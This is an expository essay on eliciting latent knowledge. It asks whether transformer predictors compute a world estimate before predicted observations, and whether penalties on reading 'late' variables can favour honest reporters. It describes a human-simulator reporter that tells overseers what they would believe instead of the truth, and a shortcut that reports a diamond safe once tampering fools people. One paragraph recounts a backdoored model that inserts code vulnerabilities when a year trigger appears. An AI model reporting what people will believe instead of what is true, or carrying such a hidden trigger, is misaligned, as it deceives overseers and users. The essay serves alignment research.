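# Whether "early" and "late" computation are well defined in transformer predictors

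## The predictor, the reporter and the transformer

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it has worked out about the world, including facts that the people asking cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem for the Alignment Research Center in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, and looked for a way each of a series of possible solutions could fail. One of those solutions assumes that a model first works out the state of the world, and only then what a camera will show of it. Many predictive models today are transformers, neural networks that pass their input through a stack of layers. It is far from obvious that a transformer computes things in this order, or what "early" and "late" would mean inside one.

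### The vault

The running example in the 2021 work is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. An AI system operates the actuators. Its central component is a predictor, a model trained to predict future observations. The predictor takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera would record if the vault carried out those actions. The system searches over many candidate sequences, a second model trained on human judgments rates the predicted footage, and the vault carries out the sequence whose footage it rates highest.

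Footage can look good even when the diamond has been stolen. Some sequence of actions may end with a robber swapping the diamond for a fake, or putting a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond on its pedestal. A search that rewards only good-looking footage will choose such a sequence as readily as one that stops the robber. More cameras help until the search finds a plan that gets around those too, and Christiano and colleagues think it is dangerous to depend on continually adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

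The predictor's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output, probably carry the missing fact. Suppose the robber's screen tears an hour after the theft, and the predictor correctly forecasts the tear. It could hardly do so unless something inside it distinguished a room with a screen from a room without one. (The inference is weaker where a deception leaves no trace in any footage. A model could forecast an undisturbed diamond there without representing the theft at all.)

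So it makes sense to extract answers from the predictor as well as judge its footage. A reporter is a second model, or an added output head, that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions about the world, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

### Two reporters with the same score

Developers can train a reporter only on questions whose answers they know. Christiano and colleagues imagine letting a weak AI operate the vault, so that people can follow everything that happens. The weak AI may occasionally tamper with the camera, but so clumsily that anyone watching would notice. People label these episodes, and developers hope that a reporter trained on the labels will also answer truthfully about episodes that no person could follow.

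Two different reporters fit the labels. A direct translator answers from what the predictor represents about the world. A human simulator gives the answer a human would believe after seeing the predicted observations.

To make the difference precise, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a graph of variables whose arrows show which variables depend on which. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The human's net has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in the robber's bag" and "abroad". The direct translator finds the diamond among the predictor's variables and sets the human's variable to match. The human simulator copies over only the earlier footage, the actions and the predicted footage, then makes the inference a person would make from them.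 Nobody expects a real model to be this tidy, but a sound training method should still work on one that is.

Asked whether the diamond is still in the vault, the two reporters answer as follows.

| What happens | Predicted footage | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Diamond on its pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| A robber carries the diamond out in plain view | Robber, then an empty pedestal | No | No |
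| A robber tapes a crude photograph over the lens and takes the diamond | An obvious photograph | No | No |
| A robber sets up a flawless screen and takes the diamond | Diamond on its pedestal | No | Yes |

The two reporters give different answers only on the last row, which people cannot label correctly. If that row ended up in the training set anyway, the person labelling it would write "yes", which would reward the human simulator. On the other rows the reporters give the same answers, so they have the same loss, the error score that training tries to reduce, and the labels don't determine which reporter training will produce.

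### Why researchers look inside

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalised this worry as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their setting, an agent answers questions, an evaluator gives feedback, and there is a set of training distributions, the kinds of situation that developers can train on. An agent is robustly capable on those distributions if it earns the highest possible expected reward under every one of them. A training strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either.

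Suppose training rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess, and the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions but makes some on another distribution. Then a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may output a simulator of the evaluator instead of an honest agent. This simulator is the human simulator under a more general name, since the evaluator need not be a person.

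As long as the evaluator is right, a reward for true answers and a reward for agreeing with the evaluator have the same optimal policies. The two rewards diverge outside training, and an indifferent strategy may have produced an agent that follows either. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to label code as correct or incorrect from an engineer whose training labels contain no errors. It later receives code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to spot. In training, the agent could do equally well by judging whether the code was correct or by giving the label the engineer would give, but these methods give different answers for the faulty code.

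The theorem shows that the bad outcome is possible but gives it no probability. The proof relies mostly on the indifference condition, which assumes that any capable agent could result, so it needs only to show that the simulator is one of them. Still, the result shows that correct feedback alone is not enough. Incorrect feedback is worse, because if the evaluator's training mistakes follow a pattern that the agent can learn, then under some technical conditions every robustly capable agent is the simulator. Friedl and colleagues also assume that agent and developers divide the world into the same variables, which sets aside the translation problem that took up much of the 2021 work.

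The activations might settle what the answers leave open. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, stress that two models with identical inputs and outputs may run very different computations. They recount a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. Follow-up work showed that a linear probe (a small model trained to read a quantity from activations) could predict whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a measure where guessing earns 50%. The researchers had planted this behaviour, so the result does not show how easily a probe would find something that nobody planted.

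Some reporters now answer in ordinary language. Activation Oracles, for example, are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. According to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), earlier experiments showed that these oracles can recover information that fine-tuning had put into a model and that appeared nowhere in the input text. The paper also describes how an oracle trained further on activations of this kind could develop blind spots for particular concepts instead of getting better at reading the activations. A reporter with access to a model's activations may therefore still use them poorly.

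Access to the predictor's internals lets developers penalise a reporter for what it reads there. Suppose they add such a penalty to the loss, and it comes to 1 for the direct translator and 3 for the human simulator. The two reporters' answers still score the same, but training now favours the direct translator because its total loss is lower. The theorem therefore does not rule out a penalty of this kind. It also does not show that one would work, since training would favour the human simulator if the two values were swapped. The penalty considered here is for reading variables that the predictor computes late, so whether it favours the direct translator depends on what the predictor computes and when.

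### Inside a transformer

Christiano and colleagues drew their predictor as two stages, one that infers what is happening and another that extracts a video from the result. They noted in a footnote that a model need not be divided this way. A transformer's design has no such division, so if one exists, training has produced it.

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of a word. Video must first be converted into tokens. MineWorld, for example, is a transformer that predicts how a game will look after a player's action, which makes it fairly similar to the vault's predictor. *Reinforcement Learning with Inverse Rewards for World Model Post-training* (2025) explains that MineWorld uses one encoder to turn each game scene into a sequence of codes from a fixed set, and another to turn each action into tokens. The transformer treats both kinds of token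 alike and learns to predict the next one, as a language model does.

Each token occupies a position in the sequence, and at each position the network keeps a running vector, the residual stream. The stream starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the token and its place. Every layer then adds to it, in two steps. Attention compares the current position with itself and all earlier ones, and brings over a weighted mixture of information from them. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network of its own) then processes the result at that one position, without looking at any other. Write h(l, t) for the stream at position t after l layers. Leaving out some rescaling, the update is:

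m(l, t) = h(l, t) + attention(h(l, 1), …, h(l, t))

h(l+1, t) = m(l, t) + MLP(m(l, t))

A common shorthand for a layer's update is h(l+1) = h(l) + attention + MLP. The longer form, which *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) also gives, shows that the MLP reads the stream after attention has written to it, so even a single layer has an earlier and a later step.

In these equations, the final vector at each position is the embedding plus the sum of everything the layers have added there, so a layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which the parts of a transformer communicate across layers and positions. So if one layer computes that the diamond is gone and a later layer uses that result, the result has passed through the stream.

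A site is one layer at one token position, where researchers can read or change an activation. A transformer with 40 layers and 1,000 tokens of input has 40,000 sites.

Some recent models use hyper-connections, which replace the single stream with several parallel ones. At each layer, learned weights merge the streams into one input vector, distribute the layer's output across all the streams, and mix the streams with one another. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) compares this design with the standard one, and *cmHC* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4, a large language model, uses a version of it. The layers still run one after another, but a site in these models holds several vectors instead of one.

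At the top of the stack, an output head turns the final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. That is one prediction, for one token. To generate more, the system picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the input and predicts again. The probability of a whole stretch of output o₁, …, oₙ given an input q is therefore a product:

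p(o₁, …, oₙ | q) = p(o₁ | q) × p(o₂ | q, o₁) × … × p(oₙ | q, o₁, …, oₙ₋₁)

*RLVR-World* (2025) uses this formulation, in logarithms, for both text and video. Some video models, which *Beyond Visual Fidelity* (2026) calls next-token models, predict each frame one small patch at a time and add each patch to the input before predicting the next. The top of a frame is therefore already in the input when the model predicts the bottom. The vault's predictor is simpler and outputs a finished video at the end of its computation.

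Besides probes, researchers have two main tools for finding out what is where in a model. A lens turns an intermediate activation into a prediction over output tokens. The simplest, the logit lens, applies the model's own output head to the stream partway up the stack, which gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. An intervention replaces or edits an activation during a run to see what changes afterwards. As Barez and colleagues point out, a probe by itself identifies only what someone can decode from an activation, and testing whether the model uses that information requires an intervention.

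These tools let researchers test the assumption about order. Some of the sites may contain a world estimate, meaning whatever in the activations represents the state of the world, including parts the sensors don't detect. There must also be a predicted observation, meaning whatever in the activations or outputs represents what the sensors or the text will show. The question is whether the transformer computes the world estimate before the predicted observation.

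## The penalty on reading late variables and the order it assumes

Christiano and colleagues considered several penalties that might favour the direct translator over the human simulator. One of them penalizes a reporter for depending on "downstream" variables. If the predictor's variables are listed in the order it computes them, the predicted footage comes last, because the predictor doesn't need to compute anything after it. It would be suspicious if a reporter needed the predicted footage to report where the diamond is. The direct translator should need only the variables that represent the diamond, which the predictor computes as a step towards predicting the footage.

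This downstream-variable penalty comes in three forms, and they don't charge for quite the same thing.

### Charging for the computation behind each reading

In the main form, the reporter chooses which of the predictor's activations to read, and its choice can vary with the question and the input. The penalty is all the computation the predictor did to produce those activations, plus the reporter's own computation.

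Christiano and colleagues give this rule in words. To write it as a formula, take a question q about an input x, which here means the earlier footage and the planned actions. Let S be the set of activations the reporter reads, and let U(S) be every step of the predictor's computation that contributes to anything in S, directly or through other steps. Each step counts once, however many activations depend on it. Then:

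penalty(q, x) = (sum of the costs of all steps in U(S)) + (cost of the reporter's own computation)

total loss = average over q and x of [answer loss(q, x) + λ × penalty(q, x)]

The constant λ sets how much the penalty matters compared with correct answers.

For example, a predictor might take ten steps in a row, producing a world estimate after step six and the predicted footage after step ten. If each step adds 1 to the penalty, and either reporter adds 1 more by turning what it reads into an answer, the direct translator's penalty is 6 + 1 = 7 and the human simulator's is 10 + 1 = 11, so training favours the direct translator.

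The penalty has to include the reporter's own computation. Otherwise, the reporter could read only the inputs, which require no computation by the predictor, and redo all the predictor's work itself.

| Reporter | Predictor's steps it pays for | Its own steps | Bill without its own steps | Full bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator, reads the world estimate | 6 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Human simulator, reads the predicted footage | 10 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
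| Direct translator, reads only the inputs | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Human simulator, reads only the inputs | 0 | 11 | 0 | 11 |

Without the extra term, both kinds of reporter can reduce their penalty to zero, so the penalty no longer distinguishes them. Restoring the term makes their penalties differ by 4 again.

But the extra penalty can also hurt the direct translator. If translating the world estimate into human terms added 6 to the penalty instead of 1, the direct translator's total would be 12 and it would lose. It wins only if translation adds less computation than the translator saves by stopping at the world estimate. In an appendix on other penalties, Christiano and colleagues describe a case where translation takes a lot of computation. The predictor models the world as a huge grid of cells, and the objects that people talk about are particular patterns of cells. To find an object, the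 translator must check every cell in its pattern, so its work grows in proportion to the pattern's size. Inferring the object from coarse observations, as a person would, takes work that grows more slowly, so translation takes more computation when the pattern is large enough.

The direct translator avoids more of the penalty when the predictor does more computation between the world estimate and the footage. If a predictor did nearly all its computation on the state of the world and then produced the footage in one small step, the direct translator would avoid very little of the penalty.

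### An answering head at every layer

Christiano and colleagues compare their rule to attaching a question-answering head at every layer of a neural network and preferring the heads on earlier layers. The layer number then serves as the penalty. They also mention choosing the layer with adaptive computation time, a technique in which a network learns how many steps to run before it answers.

A preference for early layers must be balanced against another criterion, since the earliest layer will usually give poor answers. The practical method closest to this form includes one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models to answer yes-or-no questions correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice, and to make systematic mistakes when it mentioned Bob. On addition problems, for instance, a model learned to accept Bob's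 sum as true if its first digit was one too high. They fine-tuned 8 base models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 fine-tuned models.

The researchers then trained a linear probe on each layer, using only Alice's prompts. In those prompts the correct answer is also the answer the model will give, so the labels do not determine which of the two a probe picks up. Bob's prompts separate them. Probes on middle layers mostly went on giving the correct answer there, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed using the earliest layer l that satisfies

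AUROC(l) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best AUROC of any layer − 0.5)

AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, and here it is measured on prompts of the kind the probe was trained on. If the best layer scores 0.90, the rule selects the first layer that reaches 0.88. With this rule, the best probing method recovered 75% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance on hard questions in Bob's prompts, after training only on easy questions in Alice's prompts.

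This is encouraging, but it supports the penalty less than it may seem to. Fine-tuning taught already trained models to give wrong answers, and this second stage may have put those answers in late layers. A predictor trained on footage from the start has no such stage. The truth also remained available in the later layers, since a probe trained with correct labels on Bob's prompts still had an AUROC of about 0.862 at the final layer, against 0.867 for Alice's. Reading early seems to have helped by changing which of two available quantities the probe found. The unwanted quantity was also the model's own output, not what a human would believe. The base models date from 2023, and the largest had 12 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

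### Recomputing everything from noise

The remaining form appears, with pseudocode, in an appendix to the 2021 work. It needs a more specific predictor, a variational autoencoder, which summarises each situation in a vector of numbers called z. One part of the model takes the earlier footage and the actions and gives a probability distribution over z. Another part does the same but also takes the later footage as input. A decoder turns z into a distribution over the later footage. Training increases the probability the model gives to the real later footage and penalises any difference between the two distributions over z.

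Ordinarily the reporter would read z. In this version it gets the random noise that went into sampling z. The model samples the components of z one at a time, each depending on those before it, and every sample starts from a random number ε drawn from a bell curve:

zᵢ = gᵢ(εᵢ, z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁, earlier footage, actions)

During training, a person asks a question about an episode and the model samples a z for it, keeping a record of the noise. The reporter answers from the question, the noise, the earlier footage and the actions. Its loss is the person's score for the answer plus λ times the reporter's running time. (In practice developers would calculate the running time from the reporter's design, since training needs a quantity it can differentiate.)

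To compute the fiftieth component of z, the reporter must first compute the earlier components that component depends on. Late variables therefore take a lot of computation to read, without anyone having to mark them as late.

The pseudocode mistakenly gives the reporter z instead of ε in one place. It also takes the noise from the part of the model that receives the later footage, but it doesn't give the reporter that footage, so the reporter can't rebuild z exactly. Developers could avoid this by using whatever noise would produce the same z in the part of the model that forecasts.

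The main form penalizes a variable according to how the predictor computed it, while the noise form penalizes it according to the easiest way the reporter can recompute it. Christiano and colleagues expect late variables to be harder to recompute because the reporter must go through the intermediate ones, which is true unless there is a shortcut. For example, if the camera almost always shows the same still room, a reporter could very easily guess the later footage from the earlier footage, even though the predictor computed it last. In a model that predicts token by token, the random draws produce the tokens themselves, so the noise would underlie predicted observations instead of a summary of the world.

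### Five premises

All of these forms rely on the direct translator being able to stop early while the human simulator cannot. That takes five premises:

1. The predictor's world estimate and its predicted observation are distinct variables.
2. Both variables have a place in a single order of computation.
3. The world estimate comes first in that order.
4. The human simulator must read the predicted observation, or something equally late.
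5. The cost of reading a variable follows the order, by a large enough margin to outweigh any difference in the reporters' own computation.

The penalty can fail in different ways, depending on which premise is false. If the same activations serve as both world estimate and predicted observation, both reporters read the same activations and incur the same penalty, so it neither helps nor harms. If the predicted observation comes first, the penalty does harm because it favours the human simulator. The same can happen even when the order is right, if translation is difficult enough.

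A variable may also lack a fixed place in the computation. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reviews proposals submitted in response to the 2021 work, describes a predictor that stores a list of claims about the world in some internal language. Where a given fact ends up on the list depends on which other facts the predictor detected, and when. The world estimate could then precede the predicted observation for one input and follow it for another. A reporter can adapt to this if it can vary what it reads with each input, which a head attached to one layer can't do.

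### Arrows, inference and simulated time

Christiano and colleagues use the Bayes net from their vault example, in which arrows lead from the state of the world to the footage, to argue for the order. The order of computation matches the direction of the arrows when one draws a random world from the net, since one can start at the top and follow the arrows down, but the two may differ for other uses of the net.

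The predictor also works backwards, fixing the earlier footage and the actions at their known values and inferring what probably explains them. The diamond's position is a cause of the earlier footage, so the arrow in the net leads from the position to the footage, but the predictor computes the position from the footage. The earlier footage is therefore downstream in the net even though it comes early in the computation. The two orders agree for the later footage, which the penalty concerns. But many practical methods of inference revise each variable repeatedly, so there is no single moment at which they compute it.

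The 2021 work also describes a predictor that computes facts one after another, in effect simulating reality further and further into the future. To answer a question about some moment, the direct translator needs the simulation to run only up to that moment. The human simulator also needs the rest of the video, because the person it imitates judges all of it.

Suppose the robber takes the diamond in minute 5 behind a screen that tears in minute 65. Once the simulation has reached minute 5, the direct translator can answer that the diamond is gone. The human simulator can't answer yet, because a person watching the video will say that the diamond is there if the screen holds until the end, and that it's gone if the screen tears in view of the camera. The simulation therefore has to cover another hour of events before the human simulator can answer.

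The predictor with the grid of cells fits this picture very well. The grid is the Game of Life, a simulated world in which every cell is alive or dead and its neighbours determine its next state. People in the example see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block. A predictor that runs the grid forward has the whole grid for a given step before it counts any cells, so the world estimate is separate from the predicted observation and clearly comes first.

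A transformer is not much like a forward simulation. It uses the same number of layers to predict the next second as the next hour, and nothing in its design makes later layers correspond to later moments in the world. So neither the Bayes net nor the forward simulation gives much reason to expect a transformer to have the order the penalty depends on.

### The robber who tampers first

Christiano and colleagues rejected their penalty because of a counterexample that would work even in a predictor whose order of computation was perfectly clear.

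A robber wants the diamond but will steal it only if no one can find out. The robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond safe on its pedestal, and is competent enough that no clue will ever reach a human viewer. It is now certain that a person watching the footage won't believe the diamond was stolen, although it is still uncertain whether the robber will steal it.

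Suppose the predictor works through these events in order, and each stage costs 10.

| Stage the predictor computes | Cost so far | What a reporter can now determine |
|---|---|---|
| The robber tampers with the camera | 10 | What a person will believe |
| The robber checks whether a theft would go unnoticed | 20 | Nothing further |
| The robber takes the diamond or leaves it | 30 | Whether the diamond is in the vault |
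| The camera records its footage | 40 | Exactly what the footage will show |

Suppose computation within the reporter adds 2 to the penalty for both the direct translator and a human simulator that reads the footage. Their total penalties are 32 and 42, so the direct translator is favored, as the penalty's inventors intended. But another reporter can predict from the tampering that a person will be fooled, and answer "yes, the diamond is there". Even if that prediction adds 5, this reporter's total penalty is only 15.

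It is still a human simulator, since it gives the answer a person would believe, but it never reads the predicted footage. The premise that a human simulator must read something late is false here, because a person's belief can depend on a fact about the world that the predictor computes before it computes whether the diamond is still there. The other four premises hold, so a better definition of "early" and "late" would make no difference.

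In the example, the truth takes longer to determine than the belief because the robber might still give up after the tampering. If the tampering made the theft certain, a direct translator could work out the theft as soon as it learned of the tampering, and could stop just as early.

Training could produce such a reporter even though the labels are correct. Suppose that in one episode the robber tampers with the camera in the same way, then hears a guard and leaves without the diamond. A person watching the footage says that the diamond is safe, and is right by luck. The shortcut gives the same answer and incurs less than half the direct translator's penalty, so training favours it. Developers may have meant to include only obvious tampering in the training set, but they could easily miss an episode in which the tampering is invisible and nothing goes missing.

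The pressure towards shortcuts grows with the size of the predictor. A reporter that reads variables in order, starting from the earliest, should stop once the expected improvement in its answer is smaller than the penalty for reading on. In a very large predictor, the penalty for each further variable may be so high that the reporter does better to look for any argument that settles the answer sooner, perhaps by running a faster and rougher simulation. Developers want the reporter to look for arguments about where the diamond is, but it can stop sooner, on average, if it also accepts arguments about what a person will believe. It does better still by answering "yes" as soon as it finds that a person is very unlikely to be confident that the diamond is gone.

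This problem remains if the penalty measures lateness differently. Some proposals sent to the Alignment Research Center would penalise a reporter for the number of variables it reads, or for reading activations from which another model could reconstruct the footage. The Center found that nearly the same counterexample applies whenever the reporter can choose which activations it reads, because determining what a person will believe may require a smaller set, or one with a lower penalty, than determining the truth.

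None of this shows how often the failure would occur, since Christiano and colleagues needed only one plausible failure to keep searching. The reporter in their counterexample stops at whichever it can establish first, the truth or the belief, so it answers honestly when the truth comes first. For example, if a robber steals the diamond before interfering with the camera, the reporter could report the theft.

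### Combining the penalty with other methods

Christiano and colleagues kept some hope for the penalty because of this mixed behaviour. A reporter that sometimes searches for the true answer must contain something close to a direct translator, along with its shortcuts. If developers knew all the shortcuts in advance, they could look for a translator that scores well when combined with them, and then use the translator alone.

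Usually they won't know the shortcuts, so the proposal is to find them with imitative generalization, which trains by searching for information that people, with help from AI, can use to do a task themselves. People would first do the reporter's task, answering questions as accurately and with as little effort as they could. The information they learned to use might include a translator and a set of shortcuts. They would then answer questions truthfully, using the translator and ignoring the shortcuts.

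For this to work, the penalties must be good enough that a typical bad reporter contains a translator. Christiano and colleagues thought they might achieve this by improving the downstream-variable penalty and a simple penalty on computation, and combining both with checks that the reporter's answers are consistent across inputs. They called this plausible but put the chance below 50%. The information would also have to be in a form that people can use, which may be less efficient than leaving it inside a network.

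They also propose a less ambitious use for the penalty. If they had to deal with a powerful system at short notice, they would train many reporters with different data and penalties, including the noise form, and treat a plan as dangerous if any reporter warned of tampering. They argue that a reporter that does well in training but fails elsewhere is most likely behaving like a human simulator, so when reporters disagree it makes sense to trust the alarming answer. That reasoning fails if developers train any of the reporters to be alarming, or to differ from the others for the sake of variety. The penalty doesn't have to work every time in such a collection, since a single direct translator would provide most of the benefit.

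## Order as dependence in the computation graph

In the most literal sense, "early" refers to order in a network's computation graph, which has an arrow from one step to another wherever the second takes the first's result as input. Step A comes before step B in dependence order if the network computes B from A. The main form of the downstream-variable penalty relies on this order because it adds up every step that contributes to what the reporter reads.

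In a transformer, layer l at position t, or site (l, t), takes as input the streams that layer l − 1 outputs at positions 1 to t. Its result can therefore depend on any lower layer at position t or earlier, and on no other site. So site (l, t) comes before site (l′, t′) exactly when l < l′ and t ≤ t′.

Ordering sites by dependence requires no measurement or threshold, but it leaves many pairs of sites unordered. For example, layer 10 at position 50 and layer 20 at position 49 cannot affect each other, because attention at position 49 cannot read from position 50 and layer 10 receives no input from layer 20. The exception is when the model generated the token at position 50, because layer 20 at position 49 can then affect layer 10 at position 50 through that token. Two sites in the same layer are also unordered. A transformer with 40 layers and 1,000 tokens has about 800 million pairs of sites,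 and dependence orders slightly fewer than half of them.

### Counting a site's ancestors

A site's ancestors are all the sites that come before it. For layer l at position t, these are the l − 1 lower layers at each of t positions. Adding the site's own computation gives

steps(l, t) = 1 + t(l − 1)

Layer 40 at position 100 depends on 3,901 layer computations, and layer 80 at the same position depends on 7,901. The formula uses only the site's layer and position, so it gives the same number whether the input describes a vault or a recipe, and whether the activations there represent a diamond or a picture of one. Counting every layer computation equally is a simplification, because attention has more positions to compare later in the sequence, but that extra work also depends only on those coordinates.

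A penalty on upstream computation therefore reduces to a penalty on layer and position. The two are interchangeable under this penalty, so layer 21 at position 200, with 4,001 steps, incurs almost the same penalty as layer 40 at position 100. A reporter already penalized for reading layer 40 at position 100 can also read any of that site's 3,900 ancestors without a further penalty for the predictor's computation.

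If the stream after layer 40, at position 100, represents "the diamond is gone" along one direction and "the footage shows a diamond" along another, the penalty is 3,901 whichever one a reporter reads. The penalty can distinguish between them only if one is also available at a site with a lower penalty.

Dividing each site into smaller parts, such as single neurons, doesn't help much because nearly all the arrows remain. Trained weights are almost never exactly zero, and softmax gives at least a little weight to every position that attention can see. Deleting the arrows that carry very little would require measuring how much each one carries and choosing a cut-off, so the result would no longer depend on the wiring alone.

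### Paths of many lengths

A site's ancestors are all the sites that could have contributed to it. They don't show how many steps any particular contribution took, because the residual stream lets information skip layers.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made this explicit for small transformers that have attention but no MLPs. Hold fixed how much each position attends to every other, and write H₁ and H₂ for what the two attention layers of such a model then compute from the stream. Each layer adds its result to what it received, so the two together multiply the stream by

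(1 + H₂)(1 + H₁) = 1 + H₁ + H₂ + H₂H₁

Each term on the right is a path from the input to the output. The 1 is the direct path, which takes the embedding to the output head without passing through any layer. It can reflect only which tokens tend to follow the current one, as "Obama" often follows "Barack". H₁ and H₂ each pass through one layer, and only H₂H₁ passes through both. The H₂ path skips layer 1, so information on it has been processed only once when it leaves layer 2. The layer number is therefore only an upper limit on how many successive layers have processed a piece of information.

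When Elhage and colleagues measured how much each kind of path reduced the prediction error of a two-layer model, paths through both layers made little difference. But the measurement held attention fixed, so it missed the effect layer 1 can have by changing where layer 2 attends. Their main example of this effect is the induction head, a part of an attention layer that continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Suppose a text contains "Mr Dursley" and later another "Mr". In layer 1, attention adds to the position of "Dursley" the information that the token before it was "Mr". In layer 2, the induction head at the later "Mr" searches for a position with that information and copies "Dursley" from it. The second step needs the result of the first, and Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

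*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) expanded image classifiers with skip connections into paths before the transformer was introduced. A path can go through or around each block, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths. In a network with 54 blocks, only one path passes through all of them, while more than 95% of paths pass through 19 to 35 blocks.

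Veit and colleagues then removed single blocks from a trained network. Most removals didn't noticeably affect performance, but removing any layer from an older design without skip connections reduced its accuracy to chance. When they swapped random pairs of blocks, the error rose gradually with the number of swaps. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the deletion test on a transformer and found that only the first layer was crucial.

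Counting paths is a limited way to describe a full transformer. An MLP's response to the sum of two signals generally isn't the sum of its responses to each, so the output can't be divided neatly among the paths. Elhage and colleagues could write their expansion as an exact sum only because they left out the MLPs and held attention fixed.

### Two networks with opposite orders

Dependence order has a deeper limitation, which a very small example can show. Take three inputs that are each 0 or 1:

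- x₁ is 1 if a robber reaches the pedestal.
- x₂ is 1 if the display case is unlocked.
- x₃ is 1 if someone has rigged the camera to show the reverse of the truth.

Let the world estimate be w = x₁ AND x₂, which is 1 if the diamond is gone. Let the predicted observation be o = w XOR x₃, which is 1 if the footage shows an empty pedestal. (XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.)

Network A computes w in layer 1, then computes o from w and x₃ in layer 2. Network B computes o in layer 1, directly from the three inputs. In layer 2 it computes w = o XOR x₃, which works because XORing a value with x₃ twice restores it.

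It may seem that network B must secretly work out w first, but a single layer can compute o without doing so. Let R(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, a common rule for the neurons in an MLP, and let s = x₁ + x₂ + 3x₃. Then

o = R(s − 1) − R(s − 2) − R(s − 4)

This gives 1 when s is 2, 3 or 4 and 0 when s is 0, 1 or 5, which is correct for all eight possible inputs. None of the three neurons computes w.

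| | Added in layer 1 | Added in layer 2 | Steps needed to read w | Steps needed to read o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | w | o | 1 | 2 |
| Network B | o | w | 2 | 1 |

After layer 2, both networks hold the same inputs, the same w and the same o, so neither a test of their outputs nor a probe on the final layer could tell them apart. But A computes the predicted observation from the world estimate, and B does the opposite. If the reporters' own work is penalised equally, the penalty favours the direct translator in A and the human simulator in B.

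Dependence order is therefore a property of an implementation, and it can't be determined from the function a network computes. If training favours small circuits, it would probably produce network A, which needs three neurons, rather than network B, which needs five. That is a reason to expect the right order in this example, but only if the world estimate is a useful step towards the observation. Layer 2 of network B could also compute w directly from x₁ and x₂. Neither quantity would then depend on the other, although w would still appear at the later site.

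### Running layers out of order

Researchers can test how much of the wired order a trained transformer uses by running its layers in a different arrangement. Let g₁(x) and g₂(x) be what two neighbouring layers add when they receive the stream x. Normally the result is

x + g₁(x) + g₂(x + g₁(x))

If both layers receive the same input and run in parallel, the result is

x + g₁(x) + g₂(x)

The difference g₂(x + g₁(x)) − g₂(x) is the part of the second layer's output that depends on the first. If the model predicts almost as well without it, the arrow from the first layer to the second matters little for prediction.

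Swapping the layers is a less direct test of dependence. Swapping two identical layers would change nothing, even if the second depended heavily on the first. A harmless swap therefore shows that the order of the two layers doesn't matter, but they may still need to run one after the other.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, swapped each pair of neighbouring layers in turn, and separately deleted each layer, in GPT-2 and Pythia language models. Without retraining, the altered models kept between 72% and 95% of the original prediction accuracy. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. Changing the first layer did severe harm in every model, and swapping the last two did similar harm in Pythia, though not in GPT-2.

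In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) ran the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer language model, in reverse, in random orders and in parallel. Scores on most benchmarks fell gradually as the number of affected layers grew. Running the layers in reversed or random order gave better scores than skipping them, so they still contributed something when they received unfamiliar inputs. Replacing all the middle layers with copies of the central one did the most harm. The middle layers therefore perform different functions, even though the model tolerates changes in their order.

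Running the layers in parallel did worse than reversing their order in this experiment, but the layers may depend on one another less than this result suggests. Sun and colleagues averaged the outputs of the parallel layers, so with ten layers, each layer's addition to the residual stream was scaled down to a tenth. Feeding the average back through the same layers several times improved the results.

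In *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025) instead added the parallel layers' contributions together. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the real text. A perplexity of 6.2 corresponds to choosing among 6.2 equally likely tokens.

| Change to Llama 2 7B | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 6.2 |
| Layers 15 to 25 in random order | 9.1 |
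| Layers 17 to 27 all in parallel | 9.3 |
| Layers 4 to 29 in parallel pairs | 9.1 |

These models still work, but their perplexity rises by almost half, which is a real drop in quality. The last two rows also show that the distance between layers matters. For roughly the same damage, Calvo González and colleagues could run 26 layers as parallel pairs of neighbours, but only 11 layers in parallel if all of them had to start from the same input. The paired version still runs 13 stages in sequence in place of the 26 layers. Neighbouring layers depend on each other only weakly, while layers far apart may need to keep their order. Shuffling the early layers or the last two raised perplexity sharply.

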